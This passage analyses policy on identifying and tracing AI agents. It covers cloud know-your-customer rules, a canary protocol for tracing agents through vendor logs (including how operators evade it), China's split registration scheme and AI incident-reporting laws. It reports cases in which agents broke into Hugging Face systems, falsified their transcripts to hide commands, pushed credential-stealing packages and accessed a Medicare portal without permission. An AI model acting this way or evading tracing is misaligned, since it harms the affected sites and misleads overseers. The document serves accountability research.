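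The rule would work the same way for a person, a simple script or an AI agent. It would help less with an agent like Dana's, which runs on its operator's own laptop, because there is no host to ask, only an internet provider and perhaps a model vendor.

### How banks identify customers

The idea that platforms should know their customers comes from banking. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) compared the main US proposal for cloud providers to banks' long-standing customer identification programmes. A US bank must collect the name, date of birth, address and identification number of anyone who opens an account. It then checks these details against documents, such as a passport, or other records, such as a credit agency's. The bank needs a reasonable belief, though not certainty, that it knows who the customer is. If the customer is a company, the bank generally also has to identify the people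 who control it or own at least a quarter of it.

Identifying customers is the first part of a know-your-customer system. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) also lists risk assessments, closer checks on riskier customers, continuous monitoring and reports of suspicious activity to the government.

Proponents also draw warnings from the history of bank rules. US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers split large sums into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022.

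A bank also has an advantage over a cloud host because it can see the amounts and recipients of the payments it carries. A host knows which servers a customer has rented and how heavily the customer uses them, but it generally does not look at what the software on them is doing, and some hosts sell services designed to prevent them from looking.

### The 2021 order and the 2024 proposal

President Trump (2021) issued Executive Order 13984 on foreign hackers' use of American "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented servers, storage and networks. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). According to the proposal, hackers rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones, which makes them hard to track. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record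 who their customers are.

The proposal's broad definition of a provider covers any US person or company offering computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice, including free trials and virtual private servers, which are small shares of a machine. Commerce also read the definition as covering proxy services, which relay a customer's traffic through another address, but not domain name registration. AWS would clearly count as a provider, and GitHub's Actions service might. GitHub's code storage probably would not count, and neither would a wiki.

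Suppose that a design studio in Brazil wanted to open an AWS account. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, AWS would have to obtain:

- the studio's name, its main address, the country whose law it was formed under, and the places from which it would use the service
- the names of its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25%
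- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet address
- an email address and a telephone number
- the IP addresses from which anyone accessed or administered the account, with the date and time of each access.

AWS would then have to verify the studio and its owners, using documents, other sources or both. Like a bank, it would need a reasonable belief that it knew their identities. Commerce left out national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome. AWS would also need procedures for customers it could not verify, including when to refuse them and when to restrict or close their accounts.

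If Dana and the shop's owners were American, AWS would have to take reasonable care to confirm that, but the order's other duties would not apply to the account. The exemption follows from the order's purpose and its legal basis, a set of emergency powers for dealing with foreign threats. It leaves a large gap for anyone who wants to trace agents, since an agent run by an American can do just as much damage.

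Providers would have to keep the identity records for two years after a customer closed or last used the account. AWS's event history covers only 90 days, so an investigator who arrived a year after an attack might learn who had held the account but not what it was used to do. The list of access times and IP addresses would help a little by showing when somebody had logged in and from where.

An American company that resells server space would itself count as a provider, though it could adopt the identification programme of the company it buys from. An American provider would have to make sure that each of its foreign resellers ran its own programme, and give Commerce a copy of that programme within ten days of a request. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

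Each provider would certify its programme to Commerce every year and state how many foreign customers it had not verified. The maximum civil penalty would be $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A wilful violation could lead to a $1 million fine and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

A provider could avoid the identity checks by persuading Commerce that it was good at stopping abuse. It would need a written programme for spotting warning signs, such as unusual activity or complaints from victims, and for responding by contacting the customer, suspending the account or calling the police. This exemption may suit agents better than the main rule, because a verified customer can still run a harmful agent, and monitoring might catch it during the attack.

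The proposal's other main duty would have required a provider to tell Commerce within 15 days about a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have identified the customer and given the estimated amount of computation, the expected dates, and the customer's measures for protecting the finished model. Merely running an existing model as an agent would not have triggered a report.

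### What became of the proposal

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024. AGORA's March 2025 copy of the text still listed the rule as proposed, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version since.

The 2021 order remains in force, and a White House notice of March 2026 cited it when extending the national emergency over cyberattacks. But in January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the training reports and for most of the duties concerning foreign resellers. Commerce could still finalize the customer-check requirements under the 2021 order. Because that order also covers people who sublet computing services, it might support some checks on resellers' customers too.

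The nearest thing to a successor is a rule with a different purpose, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from getting around chip export controls by renting the chips in a third country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

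"Large" here means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The measure combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it processes. Data centre companies will have to find out where their biggest customers are based, but under the rule they have no reason to check who is behind a small account.

### A scheme for very large customers

Egan and Heim published their scheme in October 2023, three months before Commerce's proposal. They wanted the US government to see who was training the most capable models and to stop foreign militaries from renting chips they could not legally buy.

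The scheme depends on a threshold for the total number of calculations a customer has run. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate this total from a customer's bills. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at about the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. A provider would track each customer's total, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Before a customer crossed it, the provider would verify the company, its directors and its owners, and ask for a general description of the project. It would report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. If a customer reached the threshold unverified, the provider would cut off access.

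Egan and Heim expected customer checks to be cheap because only a handful of customers would need them. Most customers use far less than the threshold for a check, a few use more, and hardly any are in between. The largest cloud companies could easily afford the checks.

Heim, Egan and colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which treats cloud providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. The paper gives providers four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers are doing, and enforcing rules against violators. Providers could do much of this without reading customers' data, because information they already hold can indicate how much computation a job has used and whether it is training a model or running one.

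Both papers concentrate on large amounts of computation. Egan and Heim's scheme does not cover running finished models, but in a footnote about agents they imagine a model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to obtain more computing power, perhaps to copy itself. In response, they would make sure that anyone who gets access to computing power is a legitimate legal entity. They also suggest combining their scheme with Executive Order 13984, so that very large cloud customers would get a thorough check and every customer would get at least a light one, the part of the proposal that matters for tracing agents.

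### What a rule for small servers would need

If a vendor runs the model, an agent needs little computing power of its own. Its server only has to send requests and carry out commands, which a machine costing about $5 a month can do. At that price, it would take ten million months of rent to match the estimated cost of training GPT-4. Neither the rent nor the amount of computation would help the host identify the agent, because the server does none of the AI processing and looks like a machine running a small website.

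A rule aimed at agents would therefore have to apply when anyone opens an account, whatever they intend to rent, and cover domestic customers too. In the United States, covering domestic customers would probably require a new law, since the 2021 order deals only with foreign customers.

The rule would also have to settle who the customer is when an agent fills in the form. Commerce's draft defines a customer as an individual or entity that contracts with the provider, and its examples of entities are all organisations, such as companies and partnerships. An AI agent is neither an individual nor an organisation, so the account would have to be in the name of one or the other. But the draft does not address an agent that enters its operator's details without asking, or one that invents a person. A host could deal with this by requiring a step that only a human can easily complete, such as a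 live video check.

One check per account would probably be enough. If Dana's agent created five sub-agents and each started a server under the shop's AWS account, AWS would already know whose servers they were. Checking again for each server would slow ordinary automated work and add nothing. The check matters when an agent, or the person running it, opens a new account elsewhere.

A verified name would also help only if it reached someone who could use it. Commerce designed the record-keeping requirement mainly for law enforcement, and the proposal gave victims no right to see the records. If a stranger's agent attacked the shop, the host could still decline to tell Dana who the customer was. Many victims might benefit more from requiring the host to forward their complaints to the verified customer than from learning the customer's name.

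Finally, legislators would have to decide how many kinds of platform to include. Hosts and model vendors supply what an agent needs to run, whereas code hosts, wikis and link shorteners are mostly places where it acts. Requiring identity documents on the latter sites too would affect far more people and end anonymous editing on sites like DseWiki. It may also be unnecessary, because an investigator needs only one verified account in the chain, provided the logs lead to it.

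### Identity checks by model vendors

Some model vendors have begun checking customers' identities without waiting for such a law. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that want to use some of its most advanced models through its API. Somebody from the organisation submits a government-issued ID, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026 OpenAI added identity checks for people doing legitimate security work that its safeguards might otherwise block.

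Anthropic started asking some Claude users for a government photo ID in 2026, and may also ask for a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, carries out the checks. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve companies that are more than 50% owned by companies from countries where it does not offer its products, such as China. To enforce that rule, it has to check who owns a customer, much as a bank does.

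A verified name is more useful to a vendor than to a host, because the vendor's logs connect the customer to the agent's instructions and the model's replies. The vendor can also refuse to serve the operator again, even if the operator moves the agent to a different host.

But these checks apply to particular models, uses and accounts, so an operator who uses an older model may never face one. They also do not tell a victim which vendor to ask. The anonymous operator behind the matplotlib incident used models from several vendors. Even if one of them had checked the operator's ID, Scott Shambaugh would still have had to identify the vendors and persuade one to disclose the name, or persuade a court to order it.

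### Cost, breadth, privacy and relocation

Commerce received 21 comments on an early outline of its rule in 2021, and most discussed the cost. Commerce estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total. The range is wide because Commerce did not know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. The higher number includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which Commerce expected to be unaffected. Commerce could not quantify the benefits.

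Commerce replied that many providers already collect most of the information and each could design a programme to suit its size and risks. That reply is reasonable for a rule about foreign customers, but a rule for agents would cover many more accounts. Commerce estimated that identifying a customer and keeping the records would take an employee 20 minutes on average. At that rate, a million new accounts would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 170 people. Automated document checks would reduce this considerably, though employees would still have to handle the customers who failed the checks.

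Others objected to the rule's breadth. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* drew attention to possible outside audits, advance government approval of each programme, and compulsory notices about warning signs, which Commerce had asked for comments on but not included in the draft. Commerce considered exempting small providers but decided against it because attackers could use them to reach everyone else. The reasoning is sound, since a criminal needs only one host that does not check. But without an exemption, even a two-person hosting company would have to write a programme and certify it every year.

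The privacy objection is stronger against small-server checks than against Egan and Heim's scheme. Their threshold affects a few wealthy companies, and the provider relies on billing data it already holds. A check on every customer would also cover students, journalists and exiled activists who rent a server for a website, and a leak of the records could endanger some of them. To address this, Commerce's draft would have limited which employees could see the records and required measures such as encryption. It would also have let a provider keep a description of an identity document instead of a copy. An outside company could then inspect the passport, and the host would not need to store an image of it, although it would still hold the customer's name and address.

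Several commenters expected foreign customers to move to providers in other countries. They objected mainly to a part of the rule that would let Commerce restrict or ban accounts from particular countries or people. Egan and Heim accept that the United States could lose business if it acted alone. They reply that American companies dominate cloud computing, that the US government should persuade its allies to adopt similar checks, and that it could ultimately threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused.

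This reply depends on advanced chips being scarce and mostly under American influence. An agent that needs only a $5 server can rent one almost anywhere, from a company that has never bought an advanced chip. American hosts would lose business if honest customers moved to foreign hosts, but the greater problem for attribution is that the operators with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to leave. Others would stay and use stolen credentials or resold access.

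## The view that agents should be traced only after harm

Tracing agents only after harm means leaving ordinary agents and their operators unidentified, and building a quick way to find the responsible account once somebody reports damage. Customer checks instead collect identity details from everyone who rents a server so that investigators can identify the few who misuse one.

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron and colleagues propose a method for tracing an agent after harm. An affected party would describe something the agent had read, and the model vendor would search its logs for it. Operators would not have to register in advance or disclose who they are while their agents work. The method needs no cooperation from the agent, so it could trace one that presents no ID or claims to be an ordinary browser.

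A legal argument supports the same approach. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of holding agents to account: watching what they do, giving them public reputations, blocking harmful actions in advance, and tracing an action to a legal person. The paper treats all four as useful, but only the last gives an injured party someone to sue. A platform could watch everything an anonymous agent does and still not know who should pay for the damage.

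### Planting a code and searching for it

Suppose a stranger's agent is flooding the support chat of Dana's shop with false refund claims. Dana can read the messages but can't tell who runs the agent. Under Chocron and colleagues' protocol, the trace would go like this:

1. Dana reports the agent to the company that provides the chat service. Its abuse team is one of the parties from which vendors accept tracing requests.
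2. The team replies to the agent in the chat and includes a made-up return number, RMA-7T4Q19. The agent's software passes the reply to its model, which needs it to write an answer.
3. The team notes that the agent read the message at 14:20. It sends the code to every participating vendor and asks for a search of the log from 14:19 to 14:21.
4. One vendor finds the code in a session and looks up the account.
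5. That vendor can warn the operator, suspend the account or preserve the evidence for the police. It does not have to tell Dana or the abuse team who the customer is.

The planted signal is called a canary. The search takes place inside the vendor, so the abuse team never sees other customers' sessions.

Step 2 is easy when the agent is already in a conversation. Otherwise the investigator has to guess where the agent will go next and leave the canary there. The agents on DseWiki came back to the same site for weeks, so guessing would have been simple. The agent in the Medicare case left within about an hour, so there was no chance to plant a canary. A canary that no agent reads produces no match, but it does not implicate anyone either.

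Investigators may not always need to plant something in the agent's input, because Chocron and colleagues also accept any long stretch of ordinary input that is unique within the time window. When Dana's own coding agent started a server, AWS's reply included the server's ID, and the agent's software probably passed that reply to the model. A vendor could search for the ID afterwards if AWS still had a record of the ID and the time.

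The protocol might have worked in the matplotlib case. The agent responded to comments on its proposal, so a code in a comment would probably have reached its model. The operator used several vendors, but a trace would have required only one of them to have the code in its log.

### From exact codes to combinations of properties

A return number is a lexical canary, a distinctive string that the vendor finds by exact matching. The search takes little computation, and a random number is very unlikely to appear in someone else's session. In Chocron and colleagues' tests, the search found every code that had reached the model.

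The code does not always get that far. A voice agent may mishear it, and a browsing agent may leave it out when summarising a page. When Chocron and colleagues ran marked web pages through ordinary extraction tools, nearly all the visible codes they plotted survived. When a language model did the extraction, each of those codes still survived more than 60% of the time. Chocron and colleagues recommend exact codes only for operators who are not trying to avoid tracing, because an operator who is trying to avoid it can defeat them.

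For the others they use semantic canaries, which are properties of the content, such as topic, tone or layout, that remain when the wording changes. The abuse team might write to the agent as an anxious customer who keeps mentioning a late birthday present. The vendor would then use a classifier, a small model, to score how strongly a session shows each property.

Plenty of customers are anxious, so a single property identifies nobody. The protocol therefore relies on a combination:

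- The investigator starts with a list of candidate properties that suit the setting. The list for conversations had 30.
- The investigator secretly draws *k* of them at random and works all of them into what the agent will read.
- The vendor counts a session as a match if its classifier finds at least *m* of those *k*.

With *k* = 5 and *m* = 3, the classifier can miss two of the five properties and still find the session. A list of 30 allows 142,506 different draws of five, so an operator who has the whole list still doesn't know which five are in use. Raising *m* means fewer innocent sessions match by chance, but the vendor also misses more of the marked ones. Multiplying the frequencies of the separate properties doesn't give the false-match rate, because some properties tend to occur together, so Chocron and colleagues had to measure it.

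### Three tests

They tried semantic canaries in three settings:

- **Conversations.** A language model wrote 200,000 twelve-turn chats on everyday subjects. The researchers used about 180,000 unmarked chats to measure false matches.
- **Web pages.** They marked pages from a sample of 10,000 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked ones.
- **Cyber sessions.** An agent attempted 15 security puzzles on purpose-built websites. Each attempt counted as one session, and 150 unmarked sessions served to measure false matches.

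The table gives the results for *k* = 5. In the evasion columns, the operator was trying to avoid a match, either without the list of candidate properties or with it.

| Setting | *m* | Found, no evasion | Found, evasion without the list | Found, evasion with the list | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
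| Cyber sessions | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The method is much less dependable for conversations than for web pages when the operator has the list. Planting more properties helps. With nine properties planted and a match on any four required, the vendor found 99.4% of marked conversations when the operator did not try to evade detection and 47% when the operator used the list to evade it.

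Evasion also made the agent less useful to its operator. The cyber agent solved 46% of the unmarked puzzles, 31% when seven properties were planted, and only 9% when the operator also used the list to evade. An operator who knew *k* and *m* as well could avoid every match, but would lose 84.0% of ordinary conversations, 45.9% of web pages or 42.7% of cyber sessions. Losses that large would probably ruin a mass scam, though an operator with a single valuable target might accept them.

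The chat results may not hold for real customers, who may write less predictably than the language model that wrote both the marked and the unmarked chats. In the web and cyber tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, so the classifier may have done well partly because it had more text to work with. The researchers did not run a comparison with examples of equal length. The cyber sample was also small. The 96.4% result at *k* = 5 represents 27 of 28 marked sessions, and the researchers chose the classifier's sensitivity after seeing how different settings performed.

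### 150 wrong candidates

A false-match rate of 1.5% can still produce many wrong candidates, because a vendor has to apply the search to everyone who was using its models at the time. Suppose that period contains 10,000 unmarked conversations and the one the investigator wants. The search has a 96.4% chance of returning the right conversation, but it will also return about 150 wrong ones (10,000 × 0.015), so each conversation returned has less than a 1% chance of being the right one.

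A stricter rule shortens the list but is more likely to miss the target:

| Setting | Rule | Chance of finding the marked session | Wrong candidates per 10,000 unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 150 |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 20 |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 1,060 |
| Web pages | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 200 |
| Web pages | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 23 |

Chocron and colleagues intend the output as a ranked list for an abuse team to review, and a list of 20 is short enough for that. But the investigator usually doesn't know which vendor to ask. If five vendors each searched 10,000 conversations under the strict rule, they would return about 100 wrong candidates in total, and at least four of the vendors would probably return only wrong ones.

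An investigator who is still in contact with the agent could test it twice, drawing a fresh set of properties each time. If false matches were unrelated between tests, only two or three of the 10,000 innocent conversations would match three of five properties both times, and the right conversation would still have about a 93% chance of doing so. This is probably optimistic, because a long conversation that happens to show many of the properties is more likely to match both times.

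The wrong candidates are other people's sessions, which the vendor's staff may have to read. Chocron and colleagues say that vendors should review matches before acting, and that the threshold should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A loose threshold may be acceptable if staff will only compare the candidates with the incident report, but it would not be if the vendor automatically suspended every matching account.

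Exact codes largely avoid this problem, so the protocol is most convincing for accidents. An operator whose misconfigured agent is overloading a website has no reason to hide, and a single string is enough to find the account.

### Splitting the link between two agencies

China's government has developed a different way to keep operators anonymous until something goes wrong. Under the design that He and colleagues describe, people register their agents in advance, but no platform learns who those people are. Two state agencies each hold half of the record linking an agent to a person. He and colleagues helped build the system, and He runs a company with a stake in the joint venture that operates it.

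Suppose Dana lived in China and wanted to register her coding agent. She would apply to the State Information Center, a public institution under the country's economic planning agency. The Center would send her to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which would check her identity and her face. The Ministry would give the Center a reference number but not her name. Her agent would then create a pair of cryptographic keys, and the Center would issue a credential confirming that the agent belonged to a verified person. Dana would need only one identity check, however many agents she registered. For a company, the check would use the national register of organisations.

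When a website demanded proof, the agent would use the credential to generate a fresh one for that request. The site would check the proof and keep it. The information would then be divided like this:

| Party | Holds | Does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Reference number and Dana's identity | Anything about the agent |
| State Information Center | Reference number and the agent's key and address | Dana's identity |
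| Website | Proofs from the agent | Reference number or Dana's identity |

If the agent damaged the website, a court or law enforcement agency would use the proof kept by the site to identify the agent. It would then order the Center to hand over the agent's reference number and the Ministry to look up the name filed under it. Under this arrangement, which He and colleagues call split-knowledge binding, a thief who broke into only one agency's database could not link agents to names.

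The split gives much weaker protection against the state, because only law and policy, not any technical barrier, would stop an official from misusing the process to demand the two halves. He and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that a cryptographic threshold scheme would resist abuse better. Such a scheme divides a key among several parties, and enough of them must take part before anyone can reveal the name. They say using one would have meant rebuilding the national identity service.

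The choice of agencies creates a further difficulty. The Ministry of Public Security, which holds the identities, is also in charge of China's police. In an ordinary police investigation, the investigators would belong to that ministry, so the State Information Center would be the only outside check.

Outsiders would also struggle to detect misuse. Each agency may log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs, because whoever combined them could identify people. The system would not notify Dana that somebody had traced her. He and colleagues suggest an independent oversight body and published statistics on traces, but the system has neither yet.

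The design has weaknesses for victims too. They can find out who is responsible only by persuading the authorities to start a trace. The trace may lead to somebody who was paid to register agents for another person, and one face check is enough to register any number of agents. Sub-agents that share their parent's connection to the system also share its key, so a trace would lead to Dana but would not show which of her five sub-agents had acted. A website that banned one of her agents would not recognise the next one as hers.

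Registration is voluntary under current law. An unregistered agent can use any site that does not require proof of registration, and a trace through the two agencies could not identify its operator. The canary protocol needs no registration, but it depends on a vendor's log. Neither method would identify an operator who runs an unregistered agent's model on private hardware.

### How much of the Chinese system exists

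In 2026, He and colleagues described the system as built and in internal testing, with a public launch planned for the third quarter. They had no data from its use. That quarter is over, and it is unclear whether the system launched.

Several other Chinese schemes for identifying agents are further along, and it is easy to confuse them with this one:

- In June 2026 China's market regulator published national standards for connecting agents, including a common identity framework, according to Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. Wang and Xia (2026), in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*, reported the following month that the organisers had issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents in important industries. The standards are guidance, so companies do not have to follow them.
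- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute, runs a network that registers agents and checks their identities. A centre in Xiamen began trial operation on 18 September, after one in Beijing, according to Xiamen Daily's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026). By 9 October the network was accepting applications from outside companies and developers, as Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* reported.
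- The China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the .cn domain, released a domain name system for agents in April with two companies, according to GMT8 Press' *Intelligent entity internet domain system and AI intelligent entity gateway system released* (2026). The same body issues agents' addresses in He and colleagues' design, but it is unclear whether the two systems are connected.

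These schemes show that Chinese institutions can issue identifiers to agents. None of these reports describes a two-agency trace, so the schemes are not evidence that such a trace works.

### What tracing after harm still requires

Tracing agents only after harm would spare ordinary operators from identifying themselves to every platform, but someone would still have to keep records. The canary protocol works only if the vendor still has its log of the session when a request arrives. Outside researchers found the DseWiki edits in late August, almost two months after the last one. A vendor that deleted its logs after 30 days would no longer have had any for those sessions.

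The logs would also have to cover the vendor's own experiments. OpenAI itself ran the agents in the Hugging Face, DseWiki and Medicare cases, so a search limited to customers' accounts could have missed all three.

Platforms would need to preserve what the agent read as well as what it did. A typical log entry shows that an account requested a page at 14:20, but a vendor needs some of the page's text to search for. If the site has since changed the page and kept no copy, the investigator may have nothing distinctive to send. Platforms would also need to record precise times. If a platform could place the visit only within an hour, the vendor would have to search a window thirty times as long as the two minutes in Dana's case, and would find roughly thirty times as many wrong candidates if traffic were steady. In the Chinese design, the equivalent duty is for websites to keep the proofs that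 agents present.

Tracing after harm also requires someone who is entitled to request it. If anyone could make a request, a stalker could send a code to someone's agent and try to learn whose account the agent belonged to. Chocron and colleagues would therefore limit requests to accountable organisations, such as police forces, infrastructure providers and platforms' abuse teams. Vendors would authenticate each request, record it for audit and limit how many each organisation could make. Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, and the volunteer who moderated DseWiki would not qualify on their own. GitHub's abuse team could have made a request on Shambaugh's behalf, but a small wiki has no such team, so a public body would have to accept complaints from sites like it.

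Vendors would have to agree to answer requests, or a law would have to make them. Chocron and colleagues assume that vendors take part and search honestly. They base their worry about the volume of incidents on the US government's database of software flaws. Submissions of new flaws rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the backlog kept growing even though staff processed 45% more in 2025 than in any earlier year. The comparison shows how manual review can fall behind, but it is not evidence of how many agent incidents there will be. If there are only a few each year, vendors could handle the requests by email.

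Requests from abroad would be harder to settle. He and colleagues argue that a country with strong legal protections should refuse tracing requests from one without them, unless the request has gone through an equivalent legal process. An American vendor would face the same choice if a foreign police force asked it to identify the operator of an agent that had been posting about a politician. Refusing such requests would leave some victims of real attacks without an answer, but if vendors accepted them all, governments could use the protocol to find their critics.

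## The view that developers and operators should do the reporting

Canaries, signatures and identity checks help outsiders discover what an agent's developer or operator could simply tell them. Another approach is to require developers and operators to report what their agents do. OpenAI found the Medicare access by reviewing its own transcripts, without help from the Australian portal's logs.

Developers and operators have the instructions, commands and model replies that a platform's log leaves out. They can also stop an agent everywhere, whereas a platform can only keep it off one service. Making them report would also be fairer, because AI companies profit from agents, while the volunteer who moderated DseWiki had to delete the agents' pages and gained nothing from them. And only a few companies train the most capable models, so a regulator could inspect each of them but could not inspect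 every wiki.

A developer can also see patterns that no single site can. OpenAI had the records of the agents that visited DseWiki and all the other small sites.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of similar incidents, in which agents acted without permission against real systems and people during tests (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs. It tests models that other organisations trained, so a reporting duty that covered only developers could miss incidents like these.

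### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's detailed logging rules cover only "high-risk" systems. These are AI components of certain regulated products and AI for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life. Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for operators.

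Six months would have been long enough for the Medicare case, where OpenAI gave notice 84 days after the access. But the high-risk list doesn't include an agent that researches medical spending, or the coding agent used by Dana, the programmer at the online shop. The rules would apply if the shop used an agent to rank job applicants.

The Act originally set start dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as part of the Digital Omnibus package.

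Article 73 requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national regulator. They normally have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 for a death and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. In practice, this duty also takes effect only once the high-risk rules apply.

Article 55(1)(c) matters more for the 2026 cases because it covers the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Their developers must record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

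### What counts as a "serious incident"

The Act calls an incident serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* applies this definition to the Hugging Face attack. Only harm to property could plausibly fit, and "property" seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI had no duty to report. The institute says this gap arose because legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

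The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model", such as cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters. According to the institute, this arguably covers a model that breaks into someone else's servers, because a model that copies itself out of a secure environment is the one doing the attacking. The wording could also mean only attacks on the model. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary instrument that OpenAI has signed, supports the broader reading. It requires a report when a model's involvement directly or indirectly led to a serious cybersecurity breach, and allows five days for the first report.

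The broader reading fits the purpose of the rule, which is to inform regulators of dangers they cannot see for themselves. But neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court, and a company facing a fine could reasonably argue that the Act's definition should prevail.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company never releases. It applies mainly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI said that the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not intended for public release. Another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released publicly on 9 July, two days before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. The institute argues that the Act covered the incident because Sol was involved, and that a report then had to cover the internal model too. If only internal models had taken part, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting at all.

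OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry from which programmers download shared code, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain the difference. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Medicare access.

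### Three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). It requires developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 calculations, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Institute for Law & AI criticises the law's definition of these incidents for setting too high a threshold. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or injury. A third category covers catastrophes with 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

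The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This might include the Hugging Face attack, because some agents made their transcripts show commands they had not run. But OpenAI would have to judge how much this deception had increased the risk of catastrophe, and two honest companies could reach opposite conclusions.

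Even when an incident qualifies for reporting under SB 53, the report can be brief. The developer must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a short description. The law doesn't authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. New York amended the act in 2026 to follow California's SB 53 closely, so its shorter deadline will not apply to incidents outside a definition like California's.

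Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is similar to the other two. It adds a requirement for annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described this requirement in July 2026 as a first for a state law.

### Must anyone tell the platform?

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Notice to the affected platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
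| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | National regulator | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving one of the most capable models | AI Office | Without undue delay | Not required |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not required |
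| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | New York Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Not required |

Illinois's law does not appear to require such notice either. A developer could therefore comply with all these laws without telling a site's owner that the site was hacked.

The regulator may not be able to pass a report on to an affected company. SB 53 lets California share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not list affected companies. The public gets only an annual summary.

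California may soon revise the law. Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend changes, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control. The institute has proposed that developers report any autonomous cyberattack by a model, and any escape from the developer's controls, even if no harm results. It also proposes covering models below the 10^26 threshold and letting California send confidential alerts to other developers with the same weakness. Under these proposals, the law would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but they still do not include a duty to tell the victim.

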